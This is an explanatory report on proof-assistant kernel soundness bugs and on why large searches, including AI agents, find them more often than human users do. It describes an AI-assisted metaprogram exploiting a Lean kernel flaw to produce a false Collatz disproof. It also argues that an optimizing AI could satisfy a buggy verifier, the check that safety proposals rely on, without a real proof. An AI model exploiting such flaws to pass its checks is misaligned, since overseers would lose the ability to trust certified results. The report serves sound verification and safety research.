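# Why large search processes uncover soundness bugs that human proof-assistant users never trigger

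## What does a proof checker do, and what is a soundness bug?

A proof assistant is a program that lets people write mathematical proofs and checks each step down to the axioms and elementary rules of logic. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are the best known. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists theorems that have been checked this way, including the four-colour theorem, the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres and Fermat's Last Theorem. Engineers use the same tools to prove that critical software meets its specification.

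A proof checker lets a reader trust a result without having to trust the person or program that found the proof. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes how volunteers and automated tools settled 22,028,942 questions about which algebraic laws imply which others. Human moderators could not have reviewed that many contributions, so the project relied on Lean to verify them.

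All of this trust rests on the kernel, a comparatively small program inside the proof assistant that makes the final decision to accept or reject a proof. A soundness bug is an error that lets a checker accept a proof it should reject. In decades of use, people rarely ran into one. Automated searches find them much faster. Lean's creator, de Moura, calls AI agents "very effective" at finding vulnerabilities in Lean, including its kernel (*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, 2026).

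### One small theorem, from text to verdict

Suppose A is true and B is true. Then "A and B and A" is true. Lean's tutorial *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* works through a theorem of this shape, for which a user might type:

```
theorem sandwich (A B : Prop) (ha : A) (hb : B) : A ∧ B ∧ A := by
  apply And.intro
  exact ha
  apply And.intro
  exact hb
  exact ha
```

The top line names the theorem, introduces two propositions and two assumptions (`ha`, that A holds, and `hb`, that B holds), and states the claim after the last colon. The symbol ∧ means "and", and Lean parses the claim as A ∧ (B ∧ A). The indented lines are tactics, which are instructions for building a proof. `And.intro` is the rule that a proof of X and a proof of Y together give a proof of X ∧ Y. Applying it leaves two goals, A and B ∧ A. The line `exact ha` proves A using the assumption `ha`, and the last three lines prove B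 ∧ A in the same way.

Everything that turns this text into something the kernel can check belongs to the frontend. Lean's reference manual divides the work into stages. A parser turns characters into a syntax tree, macros expand into more basic syntax, and a component called the elaborator runs the tactics and fills in whatever the user left implicit. Out comes a proof term, the low-level object that encodes the complete proof:

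```
fun A B ha hb => ⟨ha, ⟨hb, ha⟩⟩
```

This is a function that takes two propositions and a proof of each, and returns a pair whose left half is the proof of A and whose right half is another pair. According to the teaching notes *LoVeXX ALookUnderTheHood Demo*, Lean stores no trace of the tactics that built it, and a shorter script for the same theorem yields an identical term.

The kernel then checks types. In Lean's logic, a proposition is a type and a proof of it is a value of that type, so checking a proof is like checking that a program never passes text where it needs a number. `hb` has type B and `ha` has type A, so the inner pair has type B ∧ A. The outer pair therefore has type A ∧ (B ∧ A), which matches the claim, and the kernel accepts the term. If a faulty frontend had produced ⟨hb, ⟨hb, ha⟩⟩ instead, the term would have contained a proof of B where the claim requires a proof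 of A, and the kernel would have rejected it. So nobody needs to trust the frontend, which is large and which users can extend.

"And" is defined as an inductive type rather than built into the kernel. An inductive type is defined by listing the ways to build its values. `And` has one way, `And.intro`, and the natural numbers have two, zero and "one more than" an existing number. From that list the kernel generates the rules for reasoning about the type. For `And`, the rules let a user get proofs of A and of B from a proof of A ∧ B. For the natural numbers, they amount to mathematical induction. Because the kernel generates new rules of inference from users' definitions, it has to check each definition first, and a bug in the code for either step can produce wrong rules.

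A user can also skip the script and write a metaprogram, which is code that runs inside the proof assistant and can build declarations and send them straight to the kernel. It could submit ⟨ha, ⟨hb, ha⟩⟩ directly, or a term or inductive type that the ordinary frontend would never let through. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that a metaprogram, however complex, must still produce a proof in the kernel's own language. In principle this makes metaprograms harmless, but the guarantee holds only for proofs that a user exports to a file and checks separately. A metaprogram that runs in the same process as the kernel has cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted, according to Lean's release notes of 22 July 2026.

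An external checker is a separately written kernel that rechecks exported proofs. The most established one for Lean is nanoda, which is written in Rust. It would go through the same steps on the exported pair. In late November 2026, the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site, listed 36 checkers, including one written in COBOL and one in TeX, though some of the 36 were variants of one another.

The command `#print axioms sandwich` produces an axiom report, a list of every unproved assumption the theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. Here the list is empty. A theorem from ordinary mathematics may depend on up to three standard axioms, which Lean's guide to validating proofs describes as benign. An entry named `sorryAx` means that someone left a gap in a proof.

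Isabelle's kernel, by contrast, need not keep proof terms. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) describes the older design behind Isabelle, in which "theorem" is a protected data type and the only way to make a value of that type is to call one of the kernel's inference rules. The sandwich theorem would then come from calling the rule for "and" twice. A wrong rule is equally harmful in either design, and Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

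### Four failures that look alike

A machine-checked theorem can mislead even when the kernel is correct, often because the formal statement differs from what its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line "Fermat's Last Theorem", which states that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 refutes it. The statement still compiles, but no proof of it will. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives a worse example, in which one line redefines the plus sign on natural numbers as multiplication. After that, "1 + 0 = 0" passes the build, the recheck and the axiom report. The kernel is right to accept the theorem each time because it is true under that definition.

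A misstated theorem is harder to spot when the statement depends on more definitions. Xena estimates that a recent formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, and knows of nobody who claims to have carefully checked the ones for the sporadic groups. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) raises a related problem with proofs, which is that an AI translation that compiles need not follow the original written argument. This is an objection to treating the Lean code as a check of the paper, and it does not undermine the Lean theorem itself.

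The kernel catches most frontend errors by rejecting the bad term, and the user sees an error message. Errors become dangerous where a user has told Lean to trust another component. For speed, Lean can run a calculation as compiled machine code and record the answer as an axiom. In September 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits used an error in compiled code to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, compared with 13 million in Anthropic's real formal proof. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a string-slicing function that returned the empty string by its logical definition but the whole original string when compiled, and the false proof followed from that contradiction. The editor showed the proof as successful, but the axiom report listed an extra axiom from the compiled calculation, so anyone who looked could see what the proof depended on.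 The fault was in the string code, not the frontend proper, and the kernel worked correctly from a false assumption.

A kernel soundness bug does not show up in the axiom report, because the kernel has accepted the term as a genuine proof. Lean's release notes of 28 July 2026 describe a bug that let a metaprogram make the kernel accept a proof of False, the statement that is never true, "or any other theorem", since every statement follows from False. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces it to a missing check in the handling of certain inductive types. The kernel discarded one part of the definition before checking that part's type. Users writing ordinary Lean would not have encountered the bug, because the frontend checks that part and rejects the bad definition. A metaprogram bypasses the frontend, and an AI-assisted one had exploited the missing check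 to produce a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers.

An inconsistent logic would be worse, because its rules would permit a proof of False and even a perfect kernel would accept it. Gottlob Frege published such a logic in 1893, and Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 to point out a contradiction. Mario Carneiro showed that Lean's rules are consistent if standard set theory, with some additions, is consistent, as *Lean4Lean* (2024) recounts. De Moura accordingly calls the July bug an implementation error, not a flaw in the theory. His team had a fix for the missing check one hour after the report, whereas a contradiction in the rules would mean changing them and finding out which theorems could still be proved.

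The rest of this report is about kernel soundness bugs. The opposite is a completeness bug, which makes a checker reject a proof it should accept. The Lean Kernel Arena's tests cover both. On those tests, Sonanoda, an experimental variant of nanoda that skips one comparison to save time, rejected all 49 invalid proofs and accepted 100 of the 102 valid ones.

People find completeness bugs in ordinary work, when the checker rejects a correct proof and they complain. A soundness bug gives an honest user nothing to complain about, because a kernel with a missing check accepts a correct proof just as a kernel without the flaw would. Ordinary use can also fail to trigger unusual kernel behavior. According to Lean's manual, for example, some inputs make Lean's type checker run forever, but the developers know of no case outside code written for that purpose.

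### Three ways to search

A search process generates many candidates and keeps those that pass a test. Kernels suit this well because the test is easy to state (whether the kernel accepted a proof of False), and no expert has to look at the candidates that fail.

The simplest method is blind random generation. For example, a generator could fill the three places in the pair ⟨ha, ⟨hb, ha⟩⟩ at random with `ha` or `hb`. Only one of the eight possible terms proves the theorem, so a kernel that accepts any of the other seven has a bug. Real generators of this kind fill far larger templates, but they don't use the results of earlier attempts to guide later ones.

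Feedback-guided search uses the results of earlier inputs to choose new ones. In its scale of testing methods for AI systems, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) distinguishes black-box fuzzing, which uses only the system's responses, from white-box fuzzing, which also uses its internal state. Applied to a kernel, white-box fuzzing might keep any input that reaches a line of code no earlier input had reached, and then vary that input further. Evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning are also feedback-guided, but they use a score instead of checking whether an input reaches new code. The paper ranks both kinds of fuzzing above random templates and well below any method that puts a bound on the chance of failure. Fuzzing can find a bug, but failing to find one is little evidence that the kernel is sound.

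The newest searchers are AI agents that read the checker's source code. They can look for a missing check, write an input to exploit it, run the input and revise. They may need very few attempts because they don't have to discover where to look by chance. Trail of Bits found the string bug while testing GPT-5.6, a language model, on code review.

### Trusting the checker and not the AI

A good deal of thinking about AI safety depends on kernels being correct. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose that powerful AI systems should run only code that comes with a proof that it meets a formal safety requirement. AI may write the code and the proof, "but not the proof-checker". They argue that finding a proof can be very hard, because the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with length, while checking one is quick. A verifier for the Metamath system, for example,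 takes 300 lines of Python and runs in linear time. The AI's honesty and intelligence then should not matter, because even a very intelligent AI cannot prove a false statement.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a broader framework on the same basis. It combines a model of the world, a safety specification stated in terms of that model, and a verifier that certifies how far an AI system satisfies the specification. They argue that when the certificate is a formal proof, people don't need to understand the AI system or the proof, as long as they understand the verifier's few hundred lines of code.

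The argument passes quickly over the need for a correct kernel. Nobody can prove a falsehood in a consistent logic, but a machine enforces only that the kernel accepts a string as a proof. Acceptance guarantees that a proof exists only if the kernel is correct on every input, including inputs that no one with an honest proof would write. Tegmark and Omohundro describe proving as a search through an enormous space of strings for one that the verifier accepts. If the verifier has a soundness bug, some of the strings it accepts are not proofs, and nothing in the search rules them out. When no real proof exists, they are the only strings the verifier will accept. Dalrymple and colleagues, citing Goodhart's law, warn that a proxy for safety can stop being a good measure of safety once a system optimizes for it. They are discussing the specification, but the kernel's verdict is also a proxy, in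 this case for the existence of a proof.

Kernel size also matters. Lean's kernel handles nested inductive types and many other features that a 300-line verifier leaves out, and the July bug was in that additional code. Lean's developers already plan for hostile provers. In their guide to validating proofs, they class unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially "malicious" and list unaligned AI among the cases that call for the strictest procedure. In that procedure, the kernel and an external checker both examine the exported proof. The developers note that even then, the user is assuming that no bug affects all the checkers at once.

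## Why does one inconsistency let a checker certify anything?

The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture exploited a bug unrelated to whole numbers. The attack needed only a proof of False, because every statement follows from a contradiction. Logicians call this the principle of explosion.

Paulson (2024), in *Contradictions and the Principle of Explosion*, traces the classic derivation to William of Soissons, a logician in twelfth-century Paris. It starts from any statement P and its negation, and reaches an arbitrary statement Q in four lines:

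1. P (premise).
2. Not P (premise).
3. P or Q (from line 1, by or-introduction: if P is true, then "P or anything" is true).
4. Q (from lines 2 and 3, by disjunctive syllogism: if one of two statements holds and it isn't the first, it is the second).

The premises never mention Q, so the same four lines prove "not Q" equally well.

Paulson points out that this argument is circular in natural deduction, the style of rules that many proof assistants follow. Using "P or Q" there requires proving the goal twice, once assuming P and once assuming Q. When the goal is Q, the second case is immediate. In the first case, P contradicts "not P", but deriving Q from that contradiction already requires explosion. He finds a better source for the principle in the rule for "or" itself, which requires one proof of the goal for each alternative. An "or" with no alternatives is false, since none of them is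 true, and the rule then requires no proofs, so any goal follows from it.

### An empty type in Lean

Lean gets explosion in just this way. Among the rules that the kernel generates for an inductive type is an elimination rule, which asks the user to handle one case per constructor (way to build a value). "Or" has two constructors and False has none:

```
Or.elim    : A ∨ B → (A → C) → (B → C) → C
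False.elim : False → C
```

`Or.elim` takes a proof of "A or B" and an argument for each case, while `False.elim` takes only a proof of False. A printout in *Notes on Lean* shows that the underlying rule, `False.rec`, has zero "minors", the cases a user would have to supply. According to the Lean reference manual, `False.elim` can produce a proof of any proposition or a value of any type. Lean defines "not P" as a function from proofs of P to proofs of False, so applying a proof of "not P" to a proof of P gives a proof of False, which `False.elim` can turn into a proof of any proposition.

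Honest users also need the rule that anything follows from False. The manual has a function that returns "Small" for numbers below 11, "Large" for those above 13, and "Odd" for 11 and 13. A further branch covers any remaining number other than 12. No such number exists, so the programmer proves False from the branch's conditions and doesn't have to invent a return value.

Here is what an assumed proof of False does:

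```
def step (n : Nat) : Nat := if n % 2 = 0 then n / 2 else 3 * n + 1

def run : Nat → Nat → Nat
  | 0,     n => n
  | k + 1, n => run k (step n)

def Collatz : Prop := ∀ n : Nat, 0 < n → ∃ k, run k n = 1

theorem zero_eq_one (bug : False) : 0 = 1     := bug.elim
theorem collatz     (bug : False) : Collatz   := bug.elim
theorem not_collatz (bug : False) : ¬ Collatz := bug.elim
```

The definitions state the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you repeatedly halve even numbers, and triple odd numbers and add 1, every positive starting number eventually reaches 1. The last three lines use the same proof to show that 0 = 1, that the conjecture is true, and that it is false. These theorems are harmless as written because they assume `bug`, a proof of False. But if an attacker uses a soundness bug to get the kernel to accept a theorem `bug : False` with no hypotheses, Lean will accept all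 three conclusions without that assumption. Explosion isn't an axiom in Lean, so using it adds nothing to the axiom report.

### Equal severity, unequal reach

Any two bugs that yield a proof of False are therefore equally severe, even if their triggers are odd and seem unrelated to arithmetic. The Lean (2026) release notes for 22 July describe one such bug, triggered by a stray variable inside a definition whose body Lean keeps hidden. Lean's notes for 28 July describe an unrelated bug, which was behind the Collatz disproof. Its trigger was a "phantom" parameter, one that a type declares but that no field of its constructors mentions.

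The bugs did differ in who could exploit them. Only a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the 22 July bug, so it did not affect comparator, Lean's tool for judging possibly dishonest proofs. The 28 July bug did get past comparator. Lean's notes for a later release make the same distinction, separating kernel soundness bugs confined to one process from those that survive export to a file.

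Rocq's developers drew a similar distinction years earlier, when the system was still called Coq. Their running list of serious errors, *critical-bugs.md*, has separate fields for the exploit and the risk. Some of the triggers are very strange. In one version, a component that compiles proofs to machine code for speed treated the names `α` and `__U03b1_` as the same, which let a user equate True with False. Another component mixed up constructors in any type with more than 256 of them. Ordinary work could trigger another bug, a multiplication error on 32-bit machines that made every calculation with one library of large numbers wrong. The developers rated its risk "critical".

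Most of the risk notes estimate how likely an honest user is to hit the bug. Typical entries read "unlikely to be activated by chance" or "could be exploited by mistake". One gap in Coq's separate checker has a risk of "none" because exploiting it requires a specially crafted file. That rating is fair for people proving theorems they believe, but it doesn't apply to a search process, which routinely crafts files.

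### Bugs that stop short of False

Not every error in a kernel leads to a contradiction. Nothing later may use a badly typed term, or the statement it supports may be true anyway. Coq's bug list ends with a group headed "probably non exploitable", where the entry for an arithmetic bug reads "non exploitable?". Whether anyone finds an exploit depends partly on how hard people have tried. One flaw in the rules that keep types from containing themselves affected many old versions. Several developers first found exploits for newer versions, and Hugo Herbelin and Jason Gross then broke version 8.4 by adding new tricks to a colleague's exploit. For versions 8.1 to 8.3, the list records a theoretical problem but no exploit.

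An error may also be harmless until it is combined with a particular axiom. Coq has a "guard condition", a test meant to ensure that recursive definitions terminate. Coq's library of sets assumed that logically equivalent propositions are equal, an axiom that Lean also uses. The guard condition was incompatible with that axiom, so the sets library had been inconsistent from its first release, and the developers tightened the condition only in October 2014. Even a false equation need not prove every statement if the surrounding rules are weak. Paulson's example is 5 = 0, which under weak enough axioms gives arithmetic modulo 5. Lean's rules prove that different natural numbers are unequal, so in Lean 5 = 0 gives False immediately.

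Other bugs do allow a proof of False, but can take large resources to exploit. Lean's notes for 21 August 2026 describe one in the runtime, the layer that manages the kernel's memory. The runtime counts the references to each object and frees the object when the count falls to zero. With enough references, the 32-bit counter overflowed, and the runtime could then free memory that the kernel was still using. An attacker could extend the resulting corruption into a proof of False. This took at least 18 GB of free memory, which is roughly what a signed counter would require, since it overflows at 2^31 references and that many 8-byte pointers fill 17 GB. No mathematician would write such a proof, but many workstations have enough memory to run it. nanoda was safe because it doesn't use Lean's runtime.

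In 2026, AI agents told to look for a proof of False in Lean found a flaw that takes even more memory and time to trigger. It needs a structure, meaning a type with a single constructor and named fields, that has 2^32 fields. `And` has two. At 8 bytes per field, 2^32 fields would take up 34 GB before the kernel had done any work on them. Nobody will define such a type by accident, and an attacker would need the memory and the time, so the flaw ranks near the bottom for reachability. This doesn't make it less severe, because a proof of False proves just as much no matter how much computation it takes. And once someone has found a trigger, others may find a way to reach the same faulty code with less computation.

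Developers can make an inconsistency harder to exploit without knowing of a particular bug. Since August 2026, Lean's kernel has by default rejected whole numbers larger than 128 MB, which still allows 300 million decimal digits. The limit is partly meant to keep the kernel's arithmetic within the range where the underlying arithmetic library has had plenty of use.

### Could a different logic contain the damage?

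Some logics block explosion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) defines a logic as paraconsistent if a contradiction does not entail every statement. Many such logics give up disjunctive syllogism, the rule used in the fourth line of the derivation above. These include the relevance logics, which require a conclusion to be connected with its premises.

The logic LP shows how. It allows a statement to be true, false or both, and counts an inference as valid if it never leads from premises that are all true or both to a conclusion that is only false. Suppose P is both true and false, and Q is only false. Then "not P" and "P or Q" are also both true and false, so line 4 fails. LP reads "if P then Q" as "not P or Q", so modus ponens, the step from P and "if P then Q" to Q, fails for the same reason. People use modus ponens whenever they apply a theorem to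 a case, so a usable system needs a second kind of "if" to restore it.

Other paraconsistent logics have different drawbacks. Stanisław Jaśkowski's discussive logic, from 1948, models a conversation in which different speakers contradict each other. It doesn't allow inferring "A and B" from A and B asserted separately, so the sandwich theorem of the previous section fails. Adaptive logics keep disjunctive syllogism but withdraw its results if a contradiction turns up later, so a proved theorem might not stay proved.

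The mildest change would be to delete `False.elim`, the explosion rule. When someone proposed this in a Lean community (2023) discussion, Eric Wieser replied that `False.elim` is just shorthand for `False.rec`, which is part of the type theory itself. Deleting it would also achieve little. "Not Collatz" means a function from proofs of the conjecture to proofs of False, so `fun _ => bug`, which ignores its input and returns the bad proof, disproves the conjecture without the explosion rule. The July attack produced a disproof, so it could have gone through unchanged. Paulson shows that ordinary calculation can still prove much of the rest. Given 1 = 0, multiplying both sides by m gives m = 0 and multiplying by n gives n = 0, so m = n for any two numbers.

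There is a good case for using paraconsistent logic in databases, because data entry errors and conflicting sources introduce contradictions, no general method finds them all, and a computer reasoning from the data should still not give absurd answers. In a proof library, however, a contradiction means that something has gone wrong and needs repair. More importantly, a paraconsistent logic limits what follows from a contradiction only if the checker applies the rules correctly, and a kernel with a soundness bug does not. If a missing check lets an attacker pass off a term as a proof of False, the attacker may well be able to pass one off as a proof of Collatz directly. A paraconsistent checker would also have bugs of its own.

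### Why a library can survive a bug

By the principle of explosion, an inconsistent system has a proof of every statement, but somebody still has to write that proof. Niels Bohr's theory of the atom contradicted Maxwell's equations, which it also assumed, yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that physicists did not infer every possible claim about electrons from it. Similarly, a theorem in a library built on a faulty kernel is as well supported as it was before the bug was found if its proof never relies on the faulty code. Maintainers can test this by running the library through the corrected kernel.

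Experience with honest users fits this. Schmalz (2012) asked whether stronger soundness guarantees mattered in practice. Paulson replied on the Isabelle mailing list that he had never seen a soundness bug in a prover spoil a piece of work, but that unrealistic models and incorrect axioms had spoiled many.

One false lemma could still lead to many false results. Bolan and colleagues report that in the Equational Theories Project, 8,178,279 of the possible implications between laws were true, but only 10,657 of them needed a direct proof. The rest followed by symmetry or by chaining (if law A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C). Each direct proof supports 767 results on average. Suppose an attacker had used a kernel bug to prove that the commutative law implies the "singleton" law x = y, which holds only in structures with at most one element. The singleton law implies all the others,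 so volunteers chaining results together would have concluded, using only valid steps, that the commutative law and any law that implies it also imply every law on the list.

That project would probably have noticed, because it also refuted 13,855,357 implications, and some of those refutations would have contradicted the bad lemma. Most libraries don't try to prove or refute every statement in their scope. Lean's simplifier automatically applies equations that users have marked for it, so a false equation could enter other people's proofs without their naming it. A post on the Rocq forum, *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct?*, warns that Coq's `Qed` command hides the finished proof term, so users may not know what they depend on. It recommends printing a theorem's assumptions, but that would not help here, because only a corrected kernel or a different checker would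 reject the bad lemma. Every theorem that relied on the lemma would then need a new proof, even if the theorem is true.

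## How often did people find soundness bugs before AI systems looked for them?

Rocq, formerly Coq, has the fullest public record. Its list of critical bugs has 55 entries covering version 8.0 (2004) to version 8.20 (2024), so people found between two and three a year on average. The developers had fixed 49 of them. Not all of the bugs let a user prove False by typing ordinary Coq. Some affect only the axiom report or Coq's separate checker, coqchk, and many need a hand-made file or a plugin, which is user-written code that runs inside Coq. Nineteen of the fixed bugs were in the code that decides whether two expressions compute to the same value. Much of that code exists to make calculation faster.

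Counts for other systems are harder to trust. In the 2012 mailing-list thread that Schmalz started, Mark Adams, who wrote the small prover HOL Zero, said he wanted developers to publish every soundness flaw they found. If a system has few known bugs, its developers may have kept poorer records.

### Who found Coq's bugs

Four Coq developers (Gaëtan Gilbert, Pierre-Marie Pédrot, Maxime Dénès and Guillaume Melquiond) are listed as finders in 36 of the 55 entries. Most entries don't explain how the finder came across the bug. In five entries, a developer found it while following up another bug report or an unexpected failure. An ordinary user may well have seen the first symptom in some of these cases, but it took an expert to see that the same code also allowed a proof of False.

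A change to Coq dated 23 May 2006 led to four of the entries. Coq sorts types into numbered levels, called universes, so that no type can contain itself. The change introduced "template polymorphism", which lets a single definition, such as that of lists, serve at many levels. The kernel has to track how those levels constrain each other, and it missed some of the constraints. Bruno Barras found one bug, which the developers fixed in 2011. Dénès fixed another in 2014. Gilbert found two more, which were fixed in August and November 2019, thirteen years after the change. The developers rated the August bug a "moderate risk to be activated by chance", yet years of ordinary use had not exposed it. Gilbert triggered it by explicitly making parts of a definition share a level, which looks more like testing the kernel than proving a theorem.

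Work on large libraries did expose at least one bug. In 2014, Enrico Tassi ran coqchk, Coq's separate checker, on Mathematical Components, a library of formal algebra. He found that Coq was failing to save certain universe constraints when it wrote compiled modules to disk, so a contradiction spread over several files could go unnoticed. The bug probably dated from version 8.2, and the developers noted that it "could be exploited by mistake". Tassi's discovery is a counterexample to Paulson's remark in July 2026 that he knew of no separate checker catching an error that a kernel had missed.

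Some known bugs stay open for years. VulnCheck's security advisory *coq and rocq prover print assumptions omits unsafe universe checking* describes one that has affected every version of the prover since 8.6. A user can switch off universe checking inside a module and prove False there, and `Print Assumptions` does not flag theorems that depend on that proof. However, coqchk rejects the compiled file.

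### Isabelle's circular definition

Isabelle lets users overload a constant, which means declaring its name first and defining it later, separately for each type. A plus sign can then mean one thing for numbers and another for polynomials. Kunčar and Popescu (2019), in *A Consistent Foundation for Isabelle/HOL*, show how this feature allowed a version of the liar paradox:

1. Declare a constant c, and leave its definition for later.
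2. Define a type τ whose elements are the truth values True and c. It has one element if c is true and two if c is false.
3. Define c as the statement "τ does not have exactly one element".

If c is true, τ has one element, so c is false. If c is false, τ has two elements, so c is true. Isabelle accepted all three steps, and a short proof of False followed.

Isabelle checked for circular definitions, but the check only followed links from one constant to another, and here the circle ran through a type. Isabelle2005 had barely checked overloaded definitions, and Steven Obua noticed that it accepted definitions from which one could prove that a statement equalled its own negation. Makarius Wenzel, one of Isabelle's main developers, added the check in Isabelle2007. Kunčar and Popescu found the remaining gap in 2014, along with a separate error in the termination checker that also led to a contradiction.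 Isabelle2016 included the fix for the gap. Kunčar and Popescu were studying when overloaded definitions are consistent, a question others had worked on since 1997, so they were already examining the part of the system that failed.

The repair was slow even though some developers were alarmed. In a post to the Isabelle mailing list, Kubota quotes the developer Tobias Nipkow, who wrote in 2015 that the flaw "concerns and endangers the very core of what we are doing". Nipkow complained that a fix with working code had been available for a year and that certification agencies had become worried. In the same debate, Makarius Wenzel said that people on Coq's mailing list routinely discussed "genuine logical breakdowns" without much excitement.

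### HOL Light, PVS, Agda and Lean

The prover HOL Light has a logical core of about 900 lines, against roughly 13,100 in Coq's, according to Adams's *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (2016). Adams could still prove False in it in five lines. HOL Light's users write proofs in OCaml, the language the system is written in, and at the time OCaml let programs alter text in place. HOL Light stored the name of each constant as text. Adams's script changed the name of the constant T ("true") to F ("false"). The kernel then could not distinguish the genuine theorem T from F, so an ordinary inference rule turned it into a theorem stating F. The script then changed the name back, leaving no trace.

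Adams was probing deliberately. He had already mentioned a trick like this in the 2012 thread, where he also offered $100 to anyone who found a new flaw in HOL Zero. In the 2016 paper, he took a lemma from the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, made its statement false, and got HOL Light to accept it. He printed the altered code without comment, then challenged readers to work out how he had done it. He complained that most provers have known problems of this kind and that their developers leave them unfixed.

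The prover PVS, from the research institute SRI International, had a worse reputation. Its developers wanted speed, so they built powerful automatic procedures into the kernel, and these sometimes caused soundness bugs. Griffioen and Huisman, in *A Comparison of PVS and Isabelle/HOL* (1998), mention several recent proofs that true equals false. But they report that, of the soundness bugs since fixed, people had hardly ever hit one by accident: "we know of only a single case". After several years with PVS, they were spending a lot of time working around its bugs, but most of these bugs did not affect soundness.

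Kunčar and Popescu say that Agda, another prover, has had problems similar to Coq's and Isabelle's with checking that recursive definitions terminate. Provers need this check because a definition that never terminates can be contradictory. For example, if a user could define f(x) as "not f(x)", f(x) would be true exactly when it was false.

According to *Lean4Lean*, nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its entire release history. For Lean 4, the developers added fast arithmetic on large numbers, nested inductive types and other features to the kernel, and these introduced some soundness bugs. Mario Carneiro found one while trying to prove that his own Lean checker was correct. He argues that tests are a poor way to catch soundness bugs because these bugs tend to occur where the developer "did not even consider the error condition".

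### Did anyone lose a theorem?

Apparently, no mathematician is on record as having withdrawn a published theorem because of a kernel bug. In the nearest cases, the developers changed the logic and kept the library. For example, Coq's library of real numbers assumed axioms that contradicted "impredicative Set", a permissive rule for defining data types. Hugo Herbelin and Benjamin Werner found the contradiction, and the developers dropped the rule in October 2004. The developers also kept Coq's sets library, whose conflict with the termination check had gone undetected for 17 years, according to Kunčar and Popescu.

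This is fairly good evidence about libraries that maintainers rebuild with each corrected version of the prover, but weaker evidence about finished projects that nobody updates. Adams complained that the formal proofs of the four-colour theorem, the Feit-Thompson theorem in group theory and the Kepler conjecture had received little, if any, independent scrutiny. As late as December 2025, Bolan and colleagues believed that their project on algebraic laws was the first to recheck its proofs with Carneiro's checker.

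Ordinary users sometimes think they have found a soundness bug. In *not a soundness issue*, a June 2024 thread on Lean's discussion forum, Kurkiewicz (2024) reported that his copy of Lean could prove False. It had accepted a lemma that 2n is divisible by 3 for every natural number n, which fails when n is 1. Within 25 minutes another user, Kyle Miller, had reproduced the problem and printed the axiom report, which listed `sorryAx`. One of Lean's tactics had left a gap in the proof without warning the user. The kernel had worked correctly, and the next release candidate, already out, rejected the proof.

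### Nearly correct, or hardly examined?

One explanation for the low count is that kernels are nearly correct. In a July 2026 post, Paulson makes a good case for this in systems with small kernels. HOL Light and the related prover HOL4 assume only a few basic rules. Their developers derive inductive types and recursive functions from those rules outside the kernel, where a mistake cannot produce a contradiction. He considers these two the soundest of the established systems and says Isabelle has had few bugs, "far fewer than certain other systems", though he allows that someone could find a monstrous one tomorrow. The record fits his argument, since many of the bugs in Coq and Lean 4 were in features that the HOL systems keep out of their kernels.

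Rough estimates also suggest that small kernels contain fewer bugs. *PVS GPLed*, a message on the forum of the Mizar prover, uses a rule of thumb of two bugs per thousand lines of commercial software. HOL Light's kernel had 669 lines by its count, so it might contain 1.3 bugs. At the rate the message gives for NASA's most important software, 0.2 per thousand lines, it would contain 0.13. At the same two rates, Coq's core would contain about 26 bugs or about three. Coq's list has 55 entries, but the developers kept adding code over those twenty years, and some entries concern code outside the core.

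The other explanation is that few people had looked. Heavy use by people with correct proofs is weak evidence against soundness bugs, although Adams wrote in 2012 that errors of logic in the HOL kernels were probably a small risk "because they get used so much". Coq's users worked with the 2006 change for thirteen years without exposing all of its errors.

Closer examination often turned up bugs. Kunčar and Popescu found two inconsistencies in the one part of Isabelle they were studying. Carneiro found a soundness bug by trying to verify a checker, and he notes that MetaRocq, a similar effort for Rocq, found a bug there too. This evidence is somewhat biased, because people who look hard and find nothing have less reason to publish. At least one close examination had a favorable result. John Harrison proved that the core of HOL Light correctly implements its logic, though his proof didn't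 cover the rules for definitions or tricks such as altering a constant's name.

The record suggests that people had not looked hard enough for soundness bugs in Coq and Lean 4. For the smallest kernels, it could mean either that few people looked or that the kernels are nearly correct. Searching much harder, while leaving the kernel and its ordinary use unchanged, would separate these explanations. If a kernel is nearly correct, the extra search should find almost nothing. If few people had looked, the number of known bugs should rise sharply, and many of them should be in code that users had relied on for years. Bugs only in recently added code would instead suggest that the older parts are sound. A fair comparison would also require searching large and small kernels equally hard, since HOL Light's better record could partly reflect less attention. AI systems began to supply that extra effort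 in 2026, when, as *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) recounts, two Lean releases fixed kernel soundness bugs that AI had helped to find.

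## How do machine-searched proofs differ from human-written ones as inputs?

A kernel with a soundness bug correctly accepts or rejects almost every input. A search process may reach the exceptions before people do simply because it tries more inputs, and this part of the explanation is easy to quantify.

Suppose each proof lands in the flawed region with probability p, independently of the others. One proof misses it with probability 1 − p, and n proofs all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one of them lands there is therefore:

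```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

Suppose each input has a one-in-a-billion chance of triggering a soundness bug. A library of a million theorems and definitions then has about a 0.1% chance of triggering it, and a hundred such libraries together have a little under a 10% chance. A search that tries 10^12 candidates would trigger it about 1,000 times on average, and the chance that it never does is around e^-1000, or effectively zero.

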